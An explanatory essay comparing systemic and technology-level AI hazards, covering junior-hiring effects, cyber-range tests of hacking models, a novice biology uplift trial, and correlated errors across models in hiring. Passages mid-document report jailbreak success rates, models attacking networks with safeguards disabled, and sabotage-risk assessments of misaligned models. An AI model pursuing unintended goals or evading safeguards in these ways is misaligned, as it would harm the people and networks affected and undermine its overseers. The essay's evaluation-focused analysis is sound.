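# Diffuse systemic hazards and specific technology-level hazards in AI risk

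## The two ways of describing AI risk

Researchers who study how AI could cause serious harm describe the danger in two ways. Some attribute it to particular technologies, such as a model that can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. Others attribute it to the spread of many AI systems through an economy, which changes how people and institutions behave even when most of the systems work properly.

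Suppose someone with no laboratory training asks a general-purpose model for help making a pathogen, and the model gives advice good enough to act on. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. That is weaker than a finding that the models do help. But if someone did cause harm this way, an investigator could identify the model, the conversation and the person responsible.

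Suppose several thousand firms each correctly conclude that an AI tool does the routine part of a trainee's job for less money, and so stop hiring trainees. No tool malfunctions and nobody means any harm. Some years later, all of these firms look for experienced staff and find very few, because so few people have been trained.

Some firms appear to be leaning this way. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms. Among firms with any need for entry-level staff, 31.3% expected AI to reduce such hiring over the next two years, 5.5% expected an increase and 63% expected no effect. The evidence on actual hiring is mixed. Rost and Stephany cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones, and Lambert and Schindler, who find that the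 link between AI and weaker junior hiring shrinks once they account for working from home.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models one way that a sensible choice for each firm can turn out badly for all of them. Novices learn tacit knowledge, the kind nobody can write down, by working beside experts. They would gladly pay the best experts for the chance, but they have no savings, cannot borrow against skills they do not yet have, and cannot take a wage below zero. They can offer only their labour in return, and automation makes that labour worth less. The best experts then take on fewer novices, without fully counting the income those novices would have gone on to earn. Economists call this an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people other than those who make it.

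In Ide's model, output rises as soon as firms adopt the technology, but later growth can slow. This can happen even without a fall in entry-level employment if novices end up with worse teachers. The effect can also reverse if AI saves experts enough supervision time to run more projects, because more novices may then learn from the best experts. The model therefore shows that the harm is possible but does not establish how large it would be.

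The weapons case involves a technology-level hazard, which an investigator can trace to what an identifiable model or class of models can do or tends to do. The trainee case involves a systemic hazard, which arises from interactions among many AI systems, people and institutions, even if each AI system works as intended.

People who think technology-level hazards matter most will expect danger to rise with a model's capability. They will also expect tests to give warning before release, and fixing or withholding the model to remove most of the danger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes the routine Google DeepMind follows to guard against misuse. Staff set a capability threshold (a level of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards), test the model against it, add security and access restrictions if the model reaches it, and then try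 to break these protections.

People who put systemic hazards first expect the danger to depend on how many institutions use AI, what they use it for, and how much competitive pressure they face. On this view, a model could pass every test and still contribute to the harm, and one careful developer or employer would change little. The remedies are regulation, liability, shared norms and new institutions, which change everyone's incentives.

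Few researchers hold either view in its pure form. Shah and colleagues call structural risks, their term for roughly the systemic kind, "a much bigger category" than accidental mistakes by AI systems. But they set structural risks aside because they think each tends to need its own remedy, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. Researchers mainly disagree about which kind of hazard accounts for more of the danger, and whether tools built for one help with the other.

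### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster research has a vocabulary that helps here. A hazard is a source of possible harm, and the harm is the damage itself: an eruption is a hazard whether or not it buries anyone. Exposure is how many people or institutions the hazard can reach. Vulnerability is how badly it would hurt those it reaches, which for a volcano depends on things like shelters and evacuation plans. PreventionWeb's *Hazard*, a reference page that uses the United Nations' terminology, gives the relation as a product:

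Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

If any factor is zero, there is no risk. A mild hazard can outweigh a severe one by reaching more people. A hazard that does a hundredth of the damage to each person but reaches a thousand times as many people does ten times the damage overall.

Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (*AI-Related Risk*, 2024) apply the scheme to AI and find that systems are worrying for different reasons. The hazard is the main concern with a program that detects skin cancer, since one wrong answer may lead to a death. A recommender system, which picks the next video or advertisement, may do little to any one user, but it reaches almost everyone on the platform. Social robots for older people or children with autism reach few people, and their errors are mostly social blunders, so the main concern is how susceptible those users are.

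Splitting risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability also gives policymakers more than one way to reduce it. Several governments targeted the hazard itself when they banned asbestos. Closing a cracked bridge reduces exposure without removing the hazard, and a spam filter makes its user less vulnerable to fraud without stopping the fraud. Vulnerability is also distinct from responsibility. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, reports separate ratings of the two for seven kinds of actor across 24 AI risks.

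The formula fits systemic hazards less well because it treats the three factors as separately measurable. If one firm stops training juniors, it creates no shortage, since it can hire people whom other firms trained. The hazard appears only when most firms stop training them. Exposure therefore partly creates the hazard, so nobody can measure the hazard in a small trial and scale up the result. Zanotti and colleagues suggest releasing new general-purpose systems to a limited group of users first, but they concede that some risks may emerge only at the scale of a whole society.

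### Where the structural view came from

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) brought the idea of structural risk from AI into the discussion with a short essay, *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They objected to the habit of sorting AI risks into misuse, where a person uses AI to do wrong, and accident, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. They argued that analysts who use only these two categories look at the last step before the harm. Policy then focuses on that step too, for example through ethics guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits. The causal chain is often much longer and offers more places to intervene.

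Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War as an illustration. On one prominent reading, Europe's railways helped cause the war because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the account only has to be coherent to show that the categories of accident and misuse leave something out.

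The central test in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay is whether a risk would fall if one agent behaved differently. The risk of misuse should fall if someone stops the malicious person, and the risk of an accident should fall if the engineer takes more care. Zwetsloot and Dafoe start from the thought that in many situations the risk would stay about the same, because the pressures that produced the behaviour would still be there. They compare this to an avalanche, and suggest it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the avalanche off.

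The test does not cleanly separate the two opening cases. A single firm that keeps its trainees barely changes the future supply of experts, as expected if the risk is structural. But a single developer that locks down its model may not change much either, because, as Shah and colleagues point out, an adversary can switch to a less secure system if other developers do not follow suit. The weapons case is therefore a problem with one model only while one company can build that model, and it becomes partly structural once others can.

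Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI and its surroundings influence each other. AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence, for instance, depends on each side's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to find submarines and missiles, a government that wanted only to defend itself might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, and the war that followed might involve no AI systems. They offer this as an illustration and don't judge how plausible it is. Job losses and monopolies could arise in the same indirect way.

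The conditions in which AI is developed also shape it. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars was in a fatal crash in early 2018, commentators blamed its vision system, but investigators later established that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the collision. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared that a jumpy car would compare badly with competitors' vehicles, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. Better vision software would have done little to change that decision or the pressures behind it.

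Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore wanted social scientists and historians to work on AI risk alongside engineers, and more effort to go into collective norms and institutions. They did not expect this to be easy, because domestic regulators often lack money and competence, and no international authority can impose a solution on countries. They do, however, cite the Montreal Protocol as a case where states managed to cooperate.

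### What later writers mean by "structural" and "systemic"

Later usage is looser and sometimes contradictory. Clarke and Whittlestone's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) treats structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. Asking what share of AI risk is structural makes no sense on that reading, but others do ask it. Krueger's *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), for example, puts the large majority of existential risk from AI in the structural class and likens it to climate change.

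*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) treats structural risks as a very broad class. It includes risks that begin in existing social structures, as when competition leads a company to release an untested model. It also includes risks that begin with an AI system and spread outwards, such as the use of AI to design a bioweapon, and feedback loops, such as an arms race in which each side's investment spurs the other's. Both of the opening cases then count as structural, and the term no longer distinguishes them. This broad definition may fairly describe how entangled causes are, but it gives little guidance to someone deciding whether to regulate a model or a market.

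Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, define the class more narrowly. Their definition covers harm that no human or AI intends and whose cause unfolds over enough time for people, in principle, to counteract it. One of their examples is AI increasingly taking over political and economic responsibilities. Other writers call this gradual disempowerment, meaning that humans lose influence over institutions as AI replaces the human work those institutions depend on.

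The meaning of "systemic" varies just as much. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes systemic risks as ones that require no single AI system to behave badly and for which responsibility is diffuse. Bengio and colleagues count effects on the labour market and on human autonomy as systemic risks. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) treats a group of AI agents failing at its own task as a technical problem, and calls the risk systemic when the agents' behaviour affects the wider world. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) includes failures of one model on which much critical infrastructure depends, so a systemic risk can come from a single, identifiable technology. European Union law goes further and applies the term to general-purpose models themselves.

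### Four questions inside one contrast

These definitions differ because each author has picked a different feature to define the class by. It helps to ask about the features one at a time:

- Does the harm come from one technology or from many interacting parts?
- Is the path from cause to harm short or long, counting the steps and human decisions along it?
- Does the harm fall heavily on particular victims or thinly on many?
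- Does it appear quickly or late?

The two opening cases have opposite answers to all four questions, so they seem to differ in a single way. Other cases don't follow this pattern.

| Case | Cause | Path | Harm | Appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice gets weapons help | One technology | Short | Concentrated | Quickly |
| Firms stop training juniors | Many parts | Long | Diffuse | Late |
| Uber crash | Many parts | Short | Concentrated | Quickly |
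| AI that locates nuclear forces | One technology | Long | Concentrated | Quickly |
| Recommender system | One technology | Short | Diffuse | Quickly |
| Missed skin cancer | One technology | Short | Concentrated | Late |

Some of these entries are arguable. The path to the Uber crash could be considered long if it began in the boardroom, but it took seconds if measured from the disabled brake. Even on the shorter count, the reasons for disabling the brake were spread across a market, a company and a team. Where the causes lie mostly determines who would have to change for the risk to fall.

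The number of steps between a technology and a harm is easy to confuse with the time they take. The nuclear case starts with one kind of technology, but the harm also depends on what each government believes about its own forces, what it believes its rival believes, and how both behave in a crisis. Despite these many steps, the harm could follow within days once a crisis began. More steps give policymakers more chances to intervene, but they also make the link between the technology and the harm harder to prove.

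Harm from recommender systems is hard to see because it is diffuse, meaning that it is spread thinly over many people or institutions and no single case reveals its cause. A user who feels a little more anxious this month could have many other reasons for it. Only a comparison across many users could isolate the recommender's effect, which may have been present from the first week.

The missed cancer is the reverse. It involves one patient, one program and one wrong answer, which a doctor can find by going back to the record. But until the tumour causes symptoms, the wrong answer looks like good news. Shah and colleagues recommend an "observe and mitigate" approach for most AI risks short of the most severe: release a system in stages, watch for trouble, and tighten the safeguards in response. The stages give no warning if the program goes from one clinic to a thousand before anyone discovers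 the first missed tumours.

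## The case for locating risk in particular AI technologies

Watching for trouble and then responding works only if people can survive the first cases. Those who locate AI risk in particular models are mostly thinking of harms that fail this condition, such as an engineered pandemic or an attack that shuts down a country's power grid. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some capabilities would let a person, or an AI system acting alone, cause a catastrophe.
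2. These capabilities belong to particular models, which an evaluator can identify.
3. Evaluators can measure them before a model goes into wide use.
4. Only a few developers can build such models.
5. Acting on the model is therefore early and cheap compared with acting anywhere later in the chain.

Locating risk in particular AI technologies is attractive because nobody has to predict who will attack, or where. A country has many thousands of networks that an attacker might break into, but only a few companies train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One decision by one of those companies could have the same effect as thousands of decisions by network administrators.

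Most of the argument depends on being able to measure a capability in advance, because otherwise developers do not know which model to hold back. The argument is weakened less if many developers come to have the same capability. Holding back one model then achieves less, but testing it still gives everyone else some warning. In 2026, evidence on measurement emerged in hacking and biology, two areas that worry people a great deal.

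### A hardened network with no planted way in

The hacking evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for a model to attack. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. But the network was small and weakly defended, and AISI had deliberately left a way in.

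AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, and the network follows many recommended defensive practices. This time nobody planted a route to the target, so a model had to find one itself.

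In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI published results for three OpenAI models. Constantin gives the times and costs.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI reports that, besides applying known tools, the two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired tools of their own, which it had not seen on its ranges before.

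These results support several of the premises. The capability belongs to identifiable models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. AISI also measured the capability in a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI launched the model later that month. The runs were cheap, with twelve at the median cost coming to about $2,000 in model use, not counting the five months of building.

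The models' task was easier than it would be for a criminal using the public product against a company with security staff, because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody defended the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. On the other hand, many companies are probably worse protected than a network that specialists hardened.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on Zero Energy, which puts its true success rate there above roughly 78%, with 95% confidence. But all twelve runs targeted the same network, and other networks have other weaknesses. A test with more targets shows a smaller improvement. Irregular, a security company, evaluated GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, says the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of those that Irregular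 classes as Elite. The improvement is large on both tests, but the jump from never to always succeeding on Zero Energy partly reflects the choice of a single target.

A model's measured capability also doesn't establish how much harm it will cause. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as Critical, its top level, if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal. AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are at this level. OpenAI still released them, with safeguards. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

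About one request in twelve still succeeds in OpenAI's own test, and an attacker can try again. Repeated attempts are riskier for the attacker, because OpenAI monitors high-risk accounts more closely. The Zero Energy runs are a better guide to what might happen if someone stole the model or bypassed its safeguards altogether. How likely that is, and how many networks would withstand an attack, are separate questions about exposure and vulnerability.

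Evaluators can also run out of tests that are hard enough. Both Astra models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, so evaluators can no longer use it to tell which of two very strong models is the better hacker. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". To keep measuring models before release, evaluators have to build harder ranges at least as fast as developers improve the models, which they did not do in this case.

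It is less clear whether only a few developers can build such models. AISI has not yet published Zero Energy results for other companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete an earlier multi-step range, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not confined to one family of models. Two companies are still few, but if one holds back a dangerous model, a competitor may have a similar one within a few months.

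### Novices in a laboratory

A model can break into a computer system alone because the attack happens entirely in software. Making a biological virus requires someone to handle cells and chemicals, so the danger from a chatbot depends on how much it helps that person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured this help.

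Between June and August 2025, researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. All participants had safety training and a four-hour course on using language models. After that, staff told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

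The tasks imitated reverse genetics, in which a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked with a modified virus of a kind researchers use to carry genes into cells. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so.

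The partial results, however, suggest that AI helped. In the cell task, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. Across the whole workflow, the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI is a slight hindrance, to 2.62.

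The trial found no significant difference, but AI may still have had an effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A biosecurity official would care a good deal about an increase of that size.

Still, these models seem unlikely to give these users an enormous benefit. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong chemicals, and novices may not know enough to notice. People who used the models more were no more successful with the cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like.

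The trial's simplifications could make the real danger look larger or smaller than it is. Participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project, so a real attempt would be harder. But a real attacker might have some training or work in a team, and could use a newer model than those in the trial, which date from mid-2025 and are now well behind the best. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

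The trial also took too long to check a model before release. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was running, and the results appeared six months after the last session. AISI, by contrast, tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. The measurement premise is therefore much stronger for what a model can do by itself than for what it can help people do. For biology, developers mostly have to either rely on written tests, which seem to overstate how useful a model is to a novice, or add safeguards without knowing whether they need them, as several companies did in 2025.

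### What a model tends to do

A technology-level hazard can also come from what a model tends to do. The usual worry is misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Tendencies are harder to test for than abilities. A single success proves that a model can break into a computer system, but to rule out a harmful tendency, evaluators have to know how the model would behave in situations they have not tried.

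Anthropic has published several assessments of this risk. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. In its August 2026 report, which covers the period up to mid-July, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

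Ratings like these support the measurement premise less than the cyber range does, where AISI could count how often a model broke in. "Very low" and "low" are expert judgements not based on a measured rate, so the same evidence could fit either.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, with access to some unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* argues that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. This criticism does not mean that the risk was high.

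### The objection from use and setting

Critics of this approach argue that the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, so testing the model alone cannot show how much harm it will do. Safety engineers in other fields start from the setting. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that an assessment of a self-driving car covers the road layout, speed limits and weather, an approach they call downstream safety. Work on frontier models is mostly upstream, meaning that researchers assess whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever the application.

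In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identifies six recurring patterns in how AI harm has come about. The study draws on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,200 cases of harm or near misses. CSET had already traced the events between the use of an AI system and the resulting harm in over 200 of these cases, and Hoffmann derived the six patterns from them. Because CSET had not chosen those cases at random, Hoffmann then classified a new random sample of 200 to check that the categories still fitted.

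In three of the mechanisms, someone intends harm and designs a system to do damage, misuses an ordinary one, or attacks an AI system. The others are unintentional. A system may make errors, its supervisors may fail to catch them, or a system that works properly may do damage because of where someone installed it, which Hoffmann calls integration harm. Most of the 200 sampled incidents were unintentional, and errors and malfunctions, the most common mechanism, played a part in 89.

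Some of the worst examples involve rather simple software. One testing company used a voice-recognition program to catch people who sat an English test for someone else. The program flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Such a high rate should have alerted the reviewers to a fault, but they declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the UK government cancelled visas based on their decisions. In Chicago, the police installed a system that detects the sound of gunshots. Its alerts sent officers out about 70 times a day, so they reached emergency callers later and were less likely to make an arrest.

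Hoffmann concludes that, so far, "risk of harm correlates only weakly with model capabilities", and that the context and governance of a system matter more. This counts against policies that use computing power to measure danger. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*. The same general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft legal documents or help choose tenants. These uses raise different concerns and share little beyond technical properties such as the model's size, which are easy for regulators to measure but indicate little about any particular harm.

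The CSET study's evidence is too weak to support the word "correlates". Hoffmann does not score the systems for capability or estimate how many of each kind were in use, and both are needed to calculate how often more and less capable systems cause harm. Simple systems could make up most of the database merely because they are common and have been in use longer, even if capable ones were far more dangerous per use. The study does show that a system can do serious damage without being very capable, so a regulator who examined only frontier models would miss much of the harm on record.

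Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a more fundamental argument in *AI safety is not a model property*. Suppose someone asks a model to write an email that tells a colleague a deadline is close and asks them to open the attachment. The email could be ordinary office correspondence or phishing, a message that tricks its reader into giving an attacker access. If it is phishing, the malicious content is in the attachment, which the model never sees. A model that refused all such requests would also refuse to write legitimate work emails.

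Narayanan and Kapoor see the same problem in propaganda and bioterrorism. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of true stories and add the misleading context afterwards, and most of what a bioterrorist would need to ask is ordinary biology. They therefore want most defences against misuse placed where attackers use a model's output, such as the filters that scan incoming email. They also want evaluators to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Hong and colleagues' comparison with an internet-only group is one such test.

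Narayanan and Kapoor are writing mainly about misuse and think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures, so it does little to answer worries about misalignment. They also accept that developers should train models to refuse some content, such as sexual images of children, whatever the context.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on two of their examples. They list keeping cells alive among the hard parts of making a bioweapon, but more than half of the novices in Hong and colleagues' study managed it with the internet alone. AI also helped most clearly with this task. Hardly anyone completed all three core tasks, so their broader point that information is not the main obstacle still looks reasonable, at least for the models available at the time.

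Hacking is a harder case for the missing-context argument. A model attacking a network has far more information about the situation than one writing a single email. The argument still applies, because the model may lack the information to determine whether the network's owner hired the person giving the instructions, since security firms break into clients' systems to find weaknesses. But refusing to break into hardened networks would mostly inconvenience security professionals, while refusing to write emails would make a model nearly useless.

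Narayanan and Kapoor accept this kind of trade-off in a footnote on sexual images of adults. They think it worthwhile for developers to block all nudity, even though a model cannot tell whether the person shown has consented. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes more generally that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or setting. That seems right, and the choice depends on how bad the harm is and how much legitimate use a refusal would block. The boundary can be hard to draw. Hoffmann notes that restrictions on writing malicious software may also make a model worse at writing harmless programs.

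The objection also leaves much of the cost argument intact. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that defences outside the model "impose a great cost on the rest of society", because everyone has to adapt. They recommend that evaluators attack models to give early warning of what adversaries will soon be able to do, such as using a model to automate a complex cyberattack. AISI's test gave this kind of warning. The NCSC responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments, as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Evaluators found the danger by testing a model, but much of the work of addressing it falls to the people who run networks.

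### Why past incidents may mislead

People who worry about catastrophic capabilities reply that the incident data come from systems that lacked them. CSET published its study in October 2025, six months before AISI first reported that a model had completed The Last Ones, so no sample from that period could show how much harm such a model does. Hoffmann does not suggest otherwise, and expects new capabilities to bring new kinds of failure and new harms.

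Counting incidents also gives a minor one the same weight as a disaster. Suppose one incident in 10,000 does a million times as much damage as each of the others. That incident would account for about 99% of the damage, but a random sample of 200 would miss it 98% of the time. The sample could accurately describe the usual ways AI causes harm and still omit the source of most of the damage.

The reply removes a reason for doubt, but it gives no reason to expect any particular catastrophe, and someone could use it to defend almost any fear about a future model. Evidence for a particular catastrophe has to come from tests of what models can do. At present, that evidence is much stronger for hacking than for novices making biological viruses.

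Believers in systemic hazards can make the same reply. Hoffmann's study excludes harms that seldom occur as separate events, and its examples are the effects of over-reliance on AI in education and of AI companions on relationships. It also relies on a database built from news reports, which favour dramatic events. A slow change across thousands of schools or firms would be as hard to find in that database as a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

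## Failures from shared models and interacting systems

Incident databases record failures that occurred in a particular place. But AI systems can also cause harm together, even when each one would look normal if inspected separately. They may make the same errors or react to one another, or thousands of organisations may depend on a single supplier.

### Ten employers and one applicant

Suppose a qualified woman applies to ten employers, each of which uses software that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If the employers' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model and it reads her application the same way each time, the chance is one in five.

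Suppose qualified applicants each apply to ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. The average applicant gets two wrongful rejections whether the employers' errors are independent or they all use the same model. If the errors are independent, the rejections are spread out, and almost every applicant gets past several employers. If the employers share a model, four in five applicants get no wrongful rejections, and one in five is wrongly rejected by all ten. An auditor who tests one employer will measure a 20% error rate either way, and has to follow the same applicants across employers to see the difference.

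Using different models helps only if they fail on different people. Suppose each employer has its own model, but all ten models wrongly reject the same 5% of qualified applicants, perhaps because of an unusual career history. Each employer's other errors are independent, and its total error rate is still 20%. The woman's chance of ten rejections is then about one in twenty, roughly half a million times the risk under full independence, even though three quarters of each employer's errors are independent.

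Researchers call this monoculture, by analogy with fields planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. The term covers relying on the same model as well as on different models that make the same errors.

### Why employers might all choose the same model

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that employers may converge on one model even when they would all do better not to. In their analysis, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, choosing in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluators or with an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

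If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If that firm used its own evaluators, it would often get their first choice, because the other firm would have hired someone else. Independent evaluation therefore has an advantage, and a firm whose rival uses the algorithm will switch to it only if the algorithm is more accurate than the firm's own evaluators by some margin.

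Suppose the algorithm is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own human evaluators. The firm would do better with its own evaluators if the rival also used human evaluators, because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best candidate available. The same is true of the other firm. If the algorithm then becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm prefers it whatever the other does, and both end up with worse hires than if neither had used it.

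This holds only at some levels of accuracy. Two firms that shared a perfect ranking would hire the two best candidates. The loss may also be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in another model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

### How often different models make the same mistake

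The largest measurement comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two accurate models will agree on most of the right answers. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, paired models chose the same wrong answer on 60% of these questions, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

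Models from the same company were more likely to make the same mistakes. Surprisingly, so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that continues, models will make fewer errors as they improve, but a larger share of the remaining errors will be common to all of them.

Comparing models with random choice can make their shared errors look more unusual than they are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people choose them too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a 2026 study of forecasting, found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

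Shared errors also limit the benefit of consulting several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went against it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

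The applicant needs only one of her ten employers to judge her correctly, so she cares how often all of the models fail at once. Comparing the models in pairs cannot establish this. Suppose three models answer four questions. In one case, all three miss question one, and each misses a different one of the remaining questions. In another, all three get question one right, and a different pair misses each of the remaining questions. Every model misses two questions and every pair has one miss in common in both cases, but all three fail together only in the first.

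In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All the models failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas the correlations between pairs of models would have predicted about 2.1%. Seventeen is a small number, and some of these failures may not be real, because a mistake in the answer key would make every model look wrong at once. Still, the result suggests that pairwise measurements can understate the risk that matters most here, which is that all models fail together.

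### What happens in hiring

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market using real CVs. Twenty firms with the same vacancy each picked one of 20 language models at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants in that model's ranking. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% is not an error rate.

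The same ambiguity affects the results of a study of hiring decisions. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. Each model chose between pairs of invented candidates in 76 occupations. After post-training, the share of candidates whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Much of this increase probably reflects better judgement, because the post-trained models paid more attention to skills and qualifications. But post-training also made the models 3.6% less likely to choose older candidates. This shift appeared in eight of the ten models, all eight from different developers, so the same bias can spread without anyone sharing a model.

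Evidence from actual hiring is milder. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All of the employers used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Its 555 algorithms for 1,746 positions drew largely on the same games. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none, as were 4% of those who applied for ten. By a rough calculation, the figure for four applications would have been about 3% if each position had independently turned away the average 42% of applicants.

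Bommasani and colleagues then ran the same test on an earlier experiment, in which researchers had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms with no screening company in common. The rejections in that experiment looked independent. This supports the idea that the shared supplier caused the excess, although the two datasets also differ in other ways, such as the level of the jobs. When the researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants against 495 of its algorithms, even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52 of them. Actual screening thus fell between the two extremes of the ten-employer example, and fairly far from the worst one.

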